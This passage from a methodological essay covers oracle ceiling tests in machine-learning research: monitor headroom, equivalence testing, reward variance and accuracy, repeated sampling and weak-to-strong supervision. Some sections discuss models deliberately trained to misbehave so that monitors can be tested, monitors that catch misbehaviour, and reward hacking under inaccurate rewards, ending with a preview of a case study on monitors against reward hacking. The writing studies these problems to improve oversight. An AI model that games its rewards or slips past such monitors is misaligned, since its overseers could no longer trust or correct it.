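Here *p* is the share of tasks in which the model misbehaves, and *d* is the share of those incidents that the system prevents when it has a perfect monitor. *H* can be low because either *p* or *d* is low. If *d* is low, the system cannot use the monitor's warnings well, and more frequent misbehaviour would not change that. If *d* is high and *p* is low, the value of monitoring depends on how often future models misbehave.

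Small tests make the problem worse because they can miss rare misbehaviour entirely. At a true rate of 0.1%, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 independent tasks contain no misbehaviour, in which case the measured headroom is exactly zero. At 0.3%, the chance is still 5%. Yet a small rate can matter a great deal in use, since 0.1% of a million tasks is 1,000 incidents. The minimum worthwhile effect should therefore depend on the number and severity of the incidents.

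Researchers can make up for the shortage of incidents by creating models that misbehave more often. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B on chat transcripts that demonstrate a behaviour or on invented documents that describe it. They confirmed that each model showed its behaviour more strongly than the original. A team can use models like these to estimate *d* and combine that estimate with separate forecasts of *p*.

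Suppose a perfect monitor prevents 80% of incidents in such a test. If models misbehave in 0.1% of tasks, the monitor would lower that rate by 0.08 percentage points. If they misbehave in 5% of tasks, it would lower the rate by 4 points. If the minimum worthwhile effect is 1 point, monitoring has enough headroom only if models misbehave in at least 1.25% of tasks. The funder can ask whether future models are likely to reach that rate, and the team can retest as models change.

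Implanted behaviours may differ from those that arise on their own. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training of this kind alters a small, interpretable part of a model, which may make the behaviour easier to find. Success also depended on the training method, averaging 51.3% across all tools for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest. A perfect monitor is right however well the model hides the behaviour, so these differences affect estimates for real monitors more than they affect the oracle ceiling.

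Making incidents more common also makes a real monitor's alarms look more trustworthy than they would be in use. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct:

precision = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

In this formula, *t* is the share of incidents that the monitor catches, and *f* is the share of harmless tasks that it wrongly flags. A monitor that catches 90% of incidents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless tasks has a precision of 99% if half of all tasks contain misbehaviour. If only 0.1% of tasks do, its precision is 8%.

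Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured this effect with a program that detects economic announcements from movements in stock-index futures. They ran it on three sets of candidate time windows. When every window contained an announcement, every detection was correct. When 82% of windows contained one, 91% of detections were correct, and when 10.5% did, only 18% of detections were correct.

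An oracle never raises a false alarm, so its precision is 1 at any rate of misbehaviour. A test with many incidents can therefore fairly estimate what a perfect monitor would prevent but exaggerate how much of that a real monitor would prevent. If false alarms cause serious problems, the team should recalculate the real monitor's result at the rate of misbehaviour it expects in use.

### Estimates too imprecise to exclude a worthwhile gain

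Suppose a ceiling test estimates 2 points of headroom with a standard error of 3, and the minimum worthwhile effect is 5 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 8, so the test does not rule out headroom of 5 points or more. A team might mistakenly report that the oracle made no difference because the estimate does not differ significantly from zero.

Equivalence testing addresses this mistake by assuming a difference at least as large as some margin δ, and concluding that the difference is negligible only if the data contradict that assumption. An ordinary significance test starts by assuming no difference. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) explains how to apply the method to training runs. The researcher fixes δ before the experiment and then runs two one-sided tests, one against a difference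 of δ or more and the other against a difference of −δ or less. At the 5% level, both tests reject their assumptions exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −δ and δ.

In a ceiling test, δ is the smallest worthwhile effect. A funder who wants to rule out headroom of δ or more needs only the upper test. In the example, the upper limit is 2 + 1.645 × 3, or about 6.9 points, so the test does not rule out headroom of 5 points. If the estimate stayed at 2, ruling that out would require a standard error below about 1.8, which would take roughly 2.7 times as many independent runs.

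Knopov and Shvai show how easily a study can be too small. An earlier experiment compared two training methods by how well their models distinguished familiar images from unfamiliar ones, measured by AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The methods' averages were within 0.006 of each other, but an equivalence test failed to show that the methods differed by less than 0.01. Knopov and Shvai calculate that, with two runs per method and the variation seen between runs, the test had only about a 3% chance of succeeding.

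Their formula for the number of runs per method, if the true difference is zero, is

*n* ≥ 2τ²(*z*₁₋α + *z*₍₁₊P₎⸝₂)² / δ²

Here τ² is the variance between runs, α is the significance level, *P* is the desired chance of establishing equivalence, and each *z* is the corresponding value from the standard normal distribution. With τ = 0.008, δ = 0.01, α = 0.05 and *P* = 0.8, the formula gives 11 runs per method, which a correction for small samples raises to 12. A ceiling test that needs only the upper limit would take about 9 runs per method. Halving δ would roughly quadruple the number of runs. Adding test examples cannot replace the extra runs, because it does not reduce variation between training seeds.

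The calculation's accuracy depends on the estimate of τ. When τ was estimated from only four runs, the 95% interval for the required number of runs per method was 4 to 3,542. Knopov and Shvai recommend at least five runs per method, and their experiments favour planning with a cautiously high estimate of the variance. Pairing can also reduce noise, as in Alzahrani's experiments, which compared different policies on the same simulated markets.

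Funders may disagree about the minimum worthwhile effect. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which studies what language models can report about their own computation, reports the smallest margin that the data support instead of choosing one. In the example above, a team could report that the data exclude headroom above 6.9 points. A funder who needs 8 points could then drop the direction, while one who needs 5 would ask for more runs.

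The gap measured with a selection oracle should be compared with the gap that sampling noise alone would produce, not with zero, because lucky outputs also raise the oracle's score. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) makes this comparison. In one test on geometry problems, the gap in average accuracy was 0.079, while noise alone would give 0.078 on average. The headroom of almost 8 points was therefore no evidence that choosing between the models would help.

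Huang and colleagues learned to check for noise from one of their own experiments, which they retracted. It evaluated an "alignment module", software that corrects the timestamps of events and is unrelated to AI alignment. The forecasts of an oracle that used the true timestamps differed from the baseline's by only 0.024 on a standard measure of forecast error, about as much as results varied between random seeds. No real module could have produced a detectable improvement in that set-up.

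Huang and colleagues withdrew the experiment before drawing conclusions and ask others not to cite its results, so it is not evidence against correcting timestamps. They now recommend running the oracle before comparing any real methods. If the oracle's gain is within the noise, the team can add runs or choose a more sensitive test before deciding whether to abandon the direction.

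## When perfect information is not an upper bound

Premise 1 of the argument from a low ceiling is that no feasible method can beat the oracle. This follows from decision theory if the system makes the best possible use of its information. But a system that has to learn from limited experience may do better with a less accurate signal than with the truth. The premise can also fail because the oracle's supposedly true information contains mistakes.

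### When information cannot hurt

Suppose a system can accept or discard each answer from a language model. Accepting a correct answer scores 1, accepting a wrong one scores −4, and discarding an answer scores 0. If 90% of answers are correct, accepting all of them gives an average score of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 per answer. With a perfect monitor, the system accepts only correct answers and the average rises to 0.9. If a monitor flags half of all answers at random and the system discards every flagged answer, the average falls to 0.25. But the system can ignore that monitor and keep its average of 0.5, so the best use of any monitor gives an average between 0.5 and 0.9.

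The general result is

max*ₐ* E[*u*(*a*, *s*)] ≤ E[ max*ₐ* E[*u*(*a*, *s*) | *x*] ] ≤ E[ max*ₐ* *u*(*a*, *s*) ]

Here *a* is an action, *s* is the true situation, *u* is the value of the outcome and *x* is the information from a feasible method. The three terms are the best average results with no information, with *x* and with knowledge of *s*. The first inequality holds because the decision-maker can ignore *x*. The second holds because someone who knows *s* can pick the best action in every situation.

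Premise 1 holds under five conditions. The decision-maker must choose the best action given what it knows, be able to ignore information without loss, and have the same actions available with the oracle as with the feasible method. The oracle must also supply everything relevant that the feasible method could convey. A pass/fail oracle may fail to do this if the feasible method reports how close each answer came to passing. Finally, nobody else may change their behaviour because the decision-maker is better informed.

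A selection oracle meets the conditions for an upper bound by design. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) proves that a reward model with a perfect ranking of answers is optimal for best-of-*N* sampling, in which a language model writes *N* answers and a reward model picks one.

### When a correct reward gives almost no signal

A reward used for training has to do more than identify the best answer. In a common type of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each prompt, and training makes the attempts that scored above average more likely. If all the attempts get the same score, training doesn't favor any of them, even if every score is correct.

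Suppose a model solves each training problem with probability 1 in 10,000 and makes 16 attempts per prompt. A checker marks each attempt as a pass or a fail and never makes a mistake. The chance that at least one attempt passes is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁶ ≈ 0.0016

So only about 0.16% of prompts give any signal, because all 16 attempts score zero on the rest. The model would need about 6,900 attempts at a given prompt for an even chance of at least one success.

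Now suppose each problem has two parts, and the tenth of attempts that solve only one part earn 0.5. Attempts at the same prompt now receive different scores on about 81% of prompts, so the reward can guide learning on most of them. If only complete solutions matter, this reward is less faithful to the goal than the perfect pass/fail checker, because it gives failed attempts partial credit. A team that used the perfect checker as its oracle could measure a headroom near zero and wrongly conclude that no reward would help.

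The variance of the scores shows the same difference. For a pass/fail reward with success probability *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is about 0.0001 here. With partial credit it is about 0.0225, or 225 times as large. *Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) shows that the variance of a pass/fail reward is an upper limit on the squared size of the natural gradient, a measure of how quickly the expected reward can rise for a given change in the model's behaviour.

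Adding components to a reward can keep its variance up. *SEVA* (2026), which trains a system to check factual claims, combines scores for formatting, the final verdict and several other things. The initial model made formatting errors 28% of the time, so its attempts often earned different rewards even when their verdicts were the same. However, differences in the formatting score train the model to format its answers correctly, and partial credit helps with the real task only if the behaviour it rewards leads towards complete solutions.

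### Accurate rewards that slow training down

Razin and colleagues show that the problem extends beyond pass/fail rewards. They define a reward model's accuracy as the share of answer pairs that it ranks in the same order as the true reward. Its reward variance measures how far apart it scores the answers that the language model is likely to produce:

*V* = ½ E[(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y*′))²]

where *r* is the reward and *y* and *y*′ are two independent answers to the same prompt. Accuracy depends only on the ranking, so a reward model can rank everything correctly and still give almost identical scores.

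Their first theorem concerns the time *t* that training needs to raise the average true reward by a chosen amount:

*t* ≥ *K* / ∛*V*

*V* is now the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. *K* depends on the size of the desired increase, the length of the answers and properties of the network, among other things. If *K* stays the same, cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold.

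A second theorem shows that, for any initial model, some perfectly accurate reward makes training take arbitrarily long, while some very inaccurate reward keeps the time at most proportional to 1/π, where π is the initial probability of some sufficiently good answer. The proof constructs the accurate reward by squeezing all the scores into a tiny range without changing their order. The inaccurate reward gives the good answer a high score and the others scores close to zero, mostly in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible answers, it would rank at most 0.2% of pairs correctly.

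The theorems assume that training follows exact gradients in infinitely small steps. The second theorem also gives each answer its own adjustable parameter, whereas in a real language model all answers share parameters. Razin and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on real models. In the main experiment, they trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using ArmoRM, a high-quality reward model, as the "true" reward in place of human judgement. They compared ArmoRM with five reward models trained on its preferences, and with a version of ArmoRM that had its scores divided by 1,000 on half of the prompts.

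| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the language model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Five trained reward models | 0.314 to 0.630 | 59% to 66% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, shrunk on half of the prompts | 0.111 | 100% |

The shrunken reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models did, which is unsurprising because the team had removed most of the signal from half of the prompts. It matters more for ceiling tests that, during the first couple of passes through the training data, one of the trained reward models improved the language model's true reward more than training on the unmodified true reward did.

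After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers. Its correlation with the average of variance and a broader measure of accuracy was 0.94, but these figures come from only a handful of rewards. Accuracy still matters because, with longer training, the benefit of an inaccurate reward model levels off sooner and may reverse through reward hacking. Whether the true reward is a ceiling can therefore depend on how long training lasts. Wong and colleagues found a related reversal with monitors, where a probe did better than a degraded oracle that was more accurate.

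The best reward also depends on the model being trained. Razin and colleagues tested four public reward models on several language models, and no reward model was best for all of them. One had the highest reward variance for every language model and produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was too inaccurate for those gains to carry over to the true reward.

### Errors that help

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, shows another way that wrong rewards can help. In its simulation, a model's best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre answer has 0.8, and all others have −1. If the mediocre answer is much more likely at the start, training on the true reward first makes the model produce that answer almost every time. Progress then stalls because the model hardly ever produces the best answer. If the reward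 wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the model moves directly towards the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay under the true reward can be arbitrarily long when the best answer is rare enough at the start.

Partial credit can cause the same stall. In another experiment, a small language model was trained to follow two instructions at once, one of which might be to start the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 only for following both. When one instruction was noticeably easier at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. In some further tests with instructions of very different difficulty, partial credit succeeded even when the all-or-nothing reward failed.

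In the example with 1 success in 10,000, a model trained with partial credit might therefore learn to solve one part of each problem, then stop improving. Partial credit lets the model learn from many more prompts, but a team has to run the training to find out whether it learns to solve whole problems.

### The optimal reward problem

Researchers had described the underlying issue well before they trained language models this way. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separate the goal by which a designer judges an agent from the reward that the agent learns from. Let *F*(*h*) be the value that the designer places on the agent's history *h*, the record of everything it does and experiences. The optimal reward is

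*r*\* = argmax*ᵣ* E[*F*(*h*)]

The maximum is over a set of candidate rewards, and the average is over the environments the agent might face. The history depends on the reward because the agent learns from that reward.

In one simulation by Singh and colleagues, an agent lives on a 6 × 6 grid for 75,000 time steps, with food and water in two corners chosen at random. The designer wants the agent to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. Drinking doesn't count towards this goal, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best function based only on hunger also penalised thirst. The best one gave a hungry agent −0.05 if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it was not. Too much emphasis on thirst kept the agent from eating often enough.

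In a second simulation, the agent could find food by opening boxes, but in one version no food appeared during the first half of its life. The best reward encouraged it to open boxes anyway, so it was ready to eat as soon as food appeared. An agent rewarded only for eating had to start learning to open boxes then.

For a reward used in training, the real ceiling is the result of training on *r*\*, which by definition no other candidate can beat. The designer's goal is one of the candidates, so the result of training on it is a lower bound on the ceiling. Singh and colleagues could find the ceiling by exhaustive search because their simulations were small. The same search with a large language model would need a separate training run for every candidate.

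The difference between the two rewards comes from the agent's limits. Singh and colleagues' agents used a learning method that, given unlimited experience, converges on the best behaviour for whatever reward it receives. When the agent's lifetime is limited, a hint that water matters saves it from having to discover this itself. Sorg, Singh and Lewis likewise argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that a well-designed internal reward can compensate for an agent's limitations.

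### When the ground truth is wrong

An oracle is also not an upper bound if its answers contain mistakes. Suppose 8% of the labels in a test set are wrong and the existing model is wrong on 3% of cases. Replacing the model's output with the labels raises the component's error rate from 3% to 8%. If the team measures the final result independently of the labels, the measured headroom may be negative, and a real method with a 2% error rate would beat the oracle.

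The mistake is harder to see if the team scores the system against the same faulty labels. For a yes-or-no task with independent errors, a model that is right 97% of the time agrees with labels that are right 92% of the time in 0.97 × 0.92 + 0.03 × 0.08, or about 89.5%, of cases. The oracle scores 100% because it is compared with itself, so the team would report 10.5 points of headroom, although substituting the oracle lowers true accuracy by 5 points. A new method that removed two-thirds of the model's errors, cutting them from 3% to 1%, would score only 91.2%, for a capture fraction of 0.16.

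In training, the effect of reward errors depends on whether they follow a pattern. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) shows that reward noise with an average of zero does not bias the gradient in REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, though it makes each estimate less precise. Random mistakes in pass/fail labels have a similar effect. If 8% of labels flip at random, the average reward gap between correct and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to 0.84, but correct answers still score higher. However, if only 1 attempt in 10,000 is correct, about 800 wrong attempts pass for each correct one, which makes the useful signal very hard to detect.

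Systematic errors are more dangerous, because the model can learn to produce the answers the checker wrongly accepts. Shang and colleagues point out that automatic rewards for mathematics usually do not check intermediate steps and can misread an answer's format. For programming, rewards rely on tests that cannot cover every case, so even an oracle built from a full set of correct tests may approve some faulty programs.

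### Checking whether the oracle is a bound

A team can first check how the system uses the oracle. If the oracle only picks among finished outputs, correct labels are enough to make it an upper bound. If it supplies a reward for training, the team can sample several answers per prompt from the initial model and count the prompts on which the answers' scores differ. In the example with 16 attempts, the scores would differ on fewer than 2 prompts in 1,000, so a low ceiling would give very little evidence about other rewards.

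The team should next train on shaped versions of the truth, which use the correct answers but present them differently. These versions could give partial credit, widen the gaps between scores or withhold credit from mediocre answers. If one beats the original oracle, its result becomes the new ceiling. The team should then rerun the winner with new random seeds, because the best of several noisy results is probably partly luck. Training longer or starting from a more capable model can show whether the original oracle was merely slow to learn from.

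Experts can audit the labels by reviewing the cases where the model and the labels disagree, without being told which answer came from which. In the example where the labels have an 8% error rate and the model has a 3% error rate, there would be about 105 disagreements per 1,000 cases, and the label would be wrong in about three-quarters of them. The experts should also check a random sample of the agreements, since the model and the labels may make the same mistakes, especially if the model learned from similar labels.

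Even after these checks, some untested reward might do better than every version of the truth the team tried. If a feasible method beats the oracle by more than chance can explain, premise 1 is false for that set-up. The team can still report the oracle's gain as a reference point, but a small gain no longer rules out larger gains from untried methods.

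## Why methods fall short of a high ceiling

Real methods often capture little of an oracle's headroom, even when the oracle is a true upper bound and the headroom is large. The information needed to make the right choice may not be available when the system has to choose. It may be available, but no known method can extract it, or extracting it may take more resources than the improvement justifies. A method can also depend on a proxy that stops tracking the target once the system optimises for the proxy.

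The gap between the ceiling *C* and a feasible method's result *F* has two parts:

*C* − *F* = (*C* − *C*ᵢ) + (*C*ᵢ − *F*)

The gap between the oracle ceiling and a method's result has two parts. The first runs from the oracle ceiling down to *C*ᵢ, the best result that any method could reach using only the information available when it decides. This part comes from missing information, so better algorithms cannot close it, although collecting more data might. The second part runs from *C*ᵢ down to the method's result, and it is what better methods could still gain. An ordinary ceiling test measures only the sum of the two parts.

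### Missing information and badly presented information

*BehaviorBench* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It tests how well language models predict the decisions of real users of a prediction market, where people bet on events such as interest-rate cuts. Given information about a market and a user's earlier behaviour, the model predicts, for example, whether the user will next buy or sell.

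An interface failure occurs when the model could use the evidence but the input does not present it in the right form. An observability failure occurs when even strong evidence cannot determine the answer. For example, a user's trade may depend on a budget or strategy that public records do not show.

The form of the input clearly affected accuracy. GPT-5.4 predicted the direction of trades with 75.4% accuracy when given the user's recent trades and 69.1% when given a written profile of the user. The profile worked better for predicting which side of a market the user would end up on, with 73.2% accuracy against 70.8% for recent trades. A team that tried only profiles could wrongly attribute part of its shortfall on trade direction to a lack of information.

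Most of GPT-5.4's errors, however, were the same whether it was given recent behaviour, a profile or examples from similar users. That fits an observability failure but doesn't prove one, because a better model might find a pattern in the same records that GPT-5.4 missed. Yang and colleagues therefore also supplied structured signals stronger than those in the ordinary inputs. If such a signal helps a lot, the ordinary inputs don't expose something useful. If it helps little, the information may be missing altogether, or the question may have no clear answer.

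A simpler observability failure occurs in the finance exam questions that Lin and colleagues collected, where 2,573 of the 10,198 questions had lost a table, chart or case description needed to answer them. As with the coin flips, guesses at such questions can give a selection oracle headroom that no selector could capture from the incomplete question alone.

Other headroom in the same study was at least partly predictable. One method of supplying financial formulas to GPT-4o corrected 527 wrong answers but made 660 right ones wrong. A selection oracle keeps the corrections and avoids the new errors, while a real selector has to predict which will occur. A language model's judgments of the formulas' relevance gave some indication. Supplying three formulas lowered accuracy by 1.10 points where the model judged none relevant and raised it by 2.92 points where it judged exactly one relevant.

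The classifier that captured about 5% of the headroom worked without these judgements, so the system could skip the search for formulas on most questions. It selected 404 of 5,088 questions for the search, which corrected 55 wrong answers and replaced 35 correct answers with wrong ones. Some of its shortfall may therefore come from leaving out the judgements to save computation, although nobody knows how much more a selector with access to them would have gained.

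### Repeated sampling

The largest gaps between ceilings and real methods often come from repeated sampling, in which a model attempts the same problem many times. Coverage is the share of problems with at least one correct answer among *k* attempts, so it is the ceiling for a selection oracle. If the model solves problem *i* with probability *p*ᵢ on each independent attempt, the expected coverage over *N* problems is

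*C*(*k*) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᵏ]

Coverage approaches 100% as *k* grows, provided that every problem has some chance of success.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage with up to 10,000 attempts in *Large Language Monkeys*. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. The benchmark's tests identified the successful fixes. A programmer with a new bug may not have such tests, and without them 56% is a ceiling rather than an achievable result.

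On competition mathematics, the oracle ceiling (coverage) of a small Llama 3 model rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. Among realistic methods for picking the final answer, including majority voting and a reward model, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

Majority voting reaches a plateau because more attempts only make it clearer which answer the model gives most often. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 20% of the time, one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, and scattered wrong answers otherwise. With 100 attempts, at least one is almost certain to be correct, but the common wrong answer will usually win the vote, and it wins more reliably as attempts increase. Voting can therefore solve only the problems on which the correct answer is the most common one.

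A checker that inspects each answer can do better, but its false alarms (here, wrong answers that it accepts) limit the result. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and a share *f* of wrong ones, and the system returns an accepted answer at random. With enough attempts, the system's accuracy on a problem with success probability *p* approaches

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

| Chance that an attempt is correct | Accuracy if the checker accepts 1% of wrong answers | Accuracy if it accepts 0.1% |
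|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 50% |

Coverage approaches 100% in every row. Repeated sampling raises the ceiling mostly by adding problems that the model rarely solves, which require the most accurate checker. This is one reason the likelihood ratio of a high ceiling is often close to 1.

Selecting the highest-scoring answer can even give worse results with more attempts. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is wrong but gets the highest possible score from a reward model. The system will return such an answer whenever it appears. With ten attempts, the chance of that is only 0.1%, so the reward model may be a good guide, but with 10,000 attempts and the same reward model, the chance rises to 63%.

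Later verifiers captured more of the headroom than a single reward model or a vote. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) combined many imperfect reward models and language-model judges. Their method, Weaver, estimates each one's accuracy and gives more weight to the better ones. When Weaver chose among answers from Llama 3.3 70B, average accuracy on the reasoning and mathematics tests was 87.7%, slightly above the 86.7% of o3-mini, which OpenAI had trained specifically for reasoning. The plateau that Brown and colleagues observed was therefore partly due to the selection methods they tried.

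Formal proofs are an easier case because software can check each step. A correct proof checker accepts no invalid proofs, so *f* is zero and the system can capture nearly all of the coverage. Computation then becomes the main limit. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, finding a proof takes 10,000 attempts on average, which may be more than the proof is worth.

### Selecting among altered versions of a model

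*Amplitude-Only FFN Intervention for Tool-Structured LLM Inference* applies a selection oracle to different versions of the same model. The intervention acts on the feed-forward network (FFN), the component in each layer that transforms the activations for each token. While the model writes its answer, the intervention keeps the larger activations and sets the rest to zero, without changing the model's weights. For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, the study combined six places in the network, two thresholds and two ways of ranking activations to make 24 altered versions.

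On tasks that involve choosing and calling software tools, the unaltered model scored 38.66%. An oracle that picked the best of the 24 altered outputs for each task reached 50.65%, which gives the 11.99 points of headroom mentioned earlier. The selector that captured 4.27 of those points was trained on other tasks.

A selector that used only the settings that had produced each output gained 1.76 points. When it also used features such as the output's format and the early course of generation, it gained 4.56 points. Some of the useful information was therefore in the outputs themselves, and the simpler selector had no access to it.

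According to the paper, even the positive result is "not a deployable capture estimate". The selector always had to choose an altered output, even if all 24 were worse than the original, and the study did not test a rule for keeping the original answer. Some of the features describe outputs that the model has already started or finished writing, so a live system might have to run several versions to get them. The study did not measure that overhead. The scores measure matching words or tool names, not whether the tool calls worked.

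A useful signal can arrive too late to act on. In one analysis, applying an altered version with no filter on its outputs captured 33.3% of the available corrections and exposed the system to 33.0% of the possible harms. A filter based on the finished altered output cut the harms to 13.0% but also cut the corrections to 22.2%. Because this filter needs the finished output, a system can use it only if it can write both answers before choosing one, which takes roughly twice the computation.

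The loss of 0.11 points mentioned earlier, against a headroom of 6.87, came from the study's second model, Qwen3-8B, with 12 altered versions. The study did not report a trained selector for this model because the two batches of data had inconsistent baselines. It instead applied one fixed setting to every test task, and the 95% interval for the change runs from −0.60 to 0.38. This is weak evidence against selection on Qwen3-8B, since a fixed setting does not adjust for differences between tasks.

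### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Weak-to-strong generalisation concerns a different shortfall, in which a capable model may already have the relevant knowledge but its training labels are poor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) compared a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels with the same strong model trained on correct labels. The paper introduced this test as an analogy for a future problem, when people may have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

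"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" reported the "performance gap recovered" (PGR), a capture fraction. The baseline is the weak supervisor's result, and the ceiling is the result of the strong model trained on correct labels.

The fraction varied widely by task and method. On language tasks with the widest gap between supervisor and student, ordinary training gave a median PGR of about 25%. Adding a training term that reinforced the student's own confident predictions raised it to nearly 80%. On the human preference data used to train reward models for ChatGPT, ordinary training gave a PGR of only about 10%, and rarely more than 20%.

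The labels were also a proxy that failed under optimisation. On the preference data, the student's true accuracy could rise early in training and then fall as it learned to copy the supervisor's mistakes, even though its fit to the labels kept improving.

In 2026, Anthropic reported in *Automated Alignment Researchers* that AI agents had found much better methods for one version of the problem. Human researchers who spent seven days tuning existing methods reached a PGR of 0.23, while agents based on Claude reached 0.97. The agents' best method had a PGR of 0.94 on a new mathematics dataset and 0.47 on a coding dataset. The method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it in the training set-up for its production model Claude Sonnet 4.

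A low capture fraction may reflect how little effort has gone into extraction, and a large search can raise it quickly. The search also makes the new fraction less reliable as a guide to results on other tests, because trying many methods against one test favours those that suit it.

### Oracles that see less

A more realistic oracle can show how much of a gap comes from missing information. Suppose adding retrieved formulas to 100 questions corrects 10 answers and spoils 10. A full oracle gains 10 points. If the selector can't tell the 100 questions apart, it has to treat them all the same way, so *C*ᵢ is no higher than the baseline.

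Now suppose a visible feature divides the questions into two groups of 50. Retrieval corrects 8 answers and spoils 2 in the first group, and corrects 2 and spoils 8 in the second. The best rule based on this feature uses retrieval only in the first group and gains 6 points. A real selector that used the feature and gained 3 points would have captured 30% of the full 10-point headroom, but half of the gain possible with that feature.

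An information-limited oracle chooses the best action for each pattern of visible information, so *C*ᵢ is the middle term of the inequality in the previous section. Estimating *C*ᵢ is harder than running a full oracle. If the features are detailed enough to make every test case unique, choosing the best action for each case reproduces the full oracle. The team therefore has to learn a rule for choosing actions on some cases and measure its performance on others. This gives an estimate of what current methods can extract from the visible information, not a firm upper limit.

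The self-training experiment in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* limits the information its oracle gets over time. The experiment trains a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems in ten successive rounds of up to 20 steps. Accuracy often rises and then falls within a round, so a round's final accuracy depends heavily on when training stops.

The hindsight oracle takes the highest accuracy at any step of any round. The trace oracle reads the scores in order, without access to later scores. It stops a round after three consecutive declines of more than 2 points and keeps the best score so far in that round.

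| Training procedure | Actual final accuracy | Trace oracle | Hindsight oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 11.8% | 34.2% | 37.8% |
| Training with CARE, a controller that acts between rounds | 13.8% | 35.0% | 47.9% |

Replacing the hindsight oracle with the trace oracle reduces the apparent gap from 26.0 to 22.4 points for standard training and from 34.1 to 21.2 points for CARE, so more than a third of CARE's gap depended on knowing the future. CARE also received its information too late, because it compared a round's final accuracy with its peak and could do so only after the round had ended. The decline typically began around step 17 of 20.

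The experiment also ran a stopping rule during real training. The rule set each round's length, within limits, to three steps more than the previous round took to peak, and started the next round from the best saved version of the model. It reached 22.2%, with a 95% interval from 14.1% to 28.0% over three runs. Measured from standard training, it captured about 40% of the hindsight headroom and 46% of the trace headroom.

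The trace oracle's 34.2% is a more realistic target than 37.8%, but it is neither a guaranteed result nor a strict limit, although the paper treats it as an achievable upper bound. The paper attributes the remaining gap to running the rule instead of simulating it, but the real rule also differs from the simulated one, so the choice of rule may explain part of the gap. The simulation also reuses rounds from completed training, although stopping one round earlier would have changed where the next began. And since the trace oracle follows only one stopping rule, another rule with the same information might beat it.

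### Whether past capture fractions predict new ones

A funder might try to estimate the achievable gain by multiplying a new ceiling's headroom by the fraction that earlier methods captured. The feed-forward study offers a way to check this estimate because it reports results for the same model on several datasets.

| Dataset | Headroom | Selector's gain | Capture fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes function calls | 11.01 points | 7.64 points | 0.69 |
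| Hermes function calls, single-turn | 10.62 points | 7.62 points | 0.72 |
| ToolBench, out-of-domain | 20.07 points | 6.56 points | 0.33 |
| ToolBench, in-domain | 19.43 points | 3.96 points | 0.20 |

The two Hermes datasets have similar fractions, but they are variants of the same task. A funder who applied a fraction of 0.7 to the in-domain ToolBench data would expect a gain of about 13.6 points, more than three times the actual gain. The datasets with more headroom had smaller gains. On multiple-choice questions, tested under a somewhat different procedure, a selector lowered the score by 0.08 points, although there were 0.98 points of headroom. The study also chose the selector for each dataset, so the fractions may be higher than a new user should expect.

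A change in training method can matter as much as a change of dataset. In the self-training experiment, training with the stopping rule scored 10.4 points higher than standard training under REINFORCE. Under GRPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, the average across three paired runs was 1.6 points lower with the rule than without it. Two runs improved by 2.7 and 3.7 points, but the third fell to zero in its last round. Three runs cannot show that the rule is harmful under GRPO, but the gain under REINFORCE was a poor predictor of these results.

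How researchers define the oracle also affects the fraction. If a selector's accuracy levels off while coverage keeps rising with more attempts, its capture fraction falls even though the selector is no worse. A fraction measured with 10 attempts therefore does not apply to a ceiling measured with 10,000. The same method also has different fractions under a full oracle and an information-limited one, such as the stopping rule's 40% and 46%.

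Past fractions are most useful when the new project has a similar task, the same information at the time of the decision, the same kind of oracle and a similar budget. The earlier method should also have been fixed before its final test. Even then, a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single number. With 10 points of headroom, fractions from 0.20 to 0.72 would imply gains from 2 to 7.2 points. If the minimum worthwhile effect were 4 points, that range would leave the decision open. The funder would then learn more from a small trial of a real selector on the new task than from another average of old results.

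## A case study of monitors against reward hacking

*Steering RL Training*, published in December 2025, tested a perfect monitor, degraded versions of it and two realistic monitors in the same training set-up, so its results show both the ceiling and how close the realistic monitors came to it. In 2026 the same team repeated the work with more runs and different monitors, and one of the most encouraging results did not replicate.

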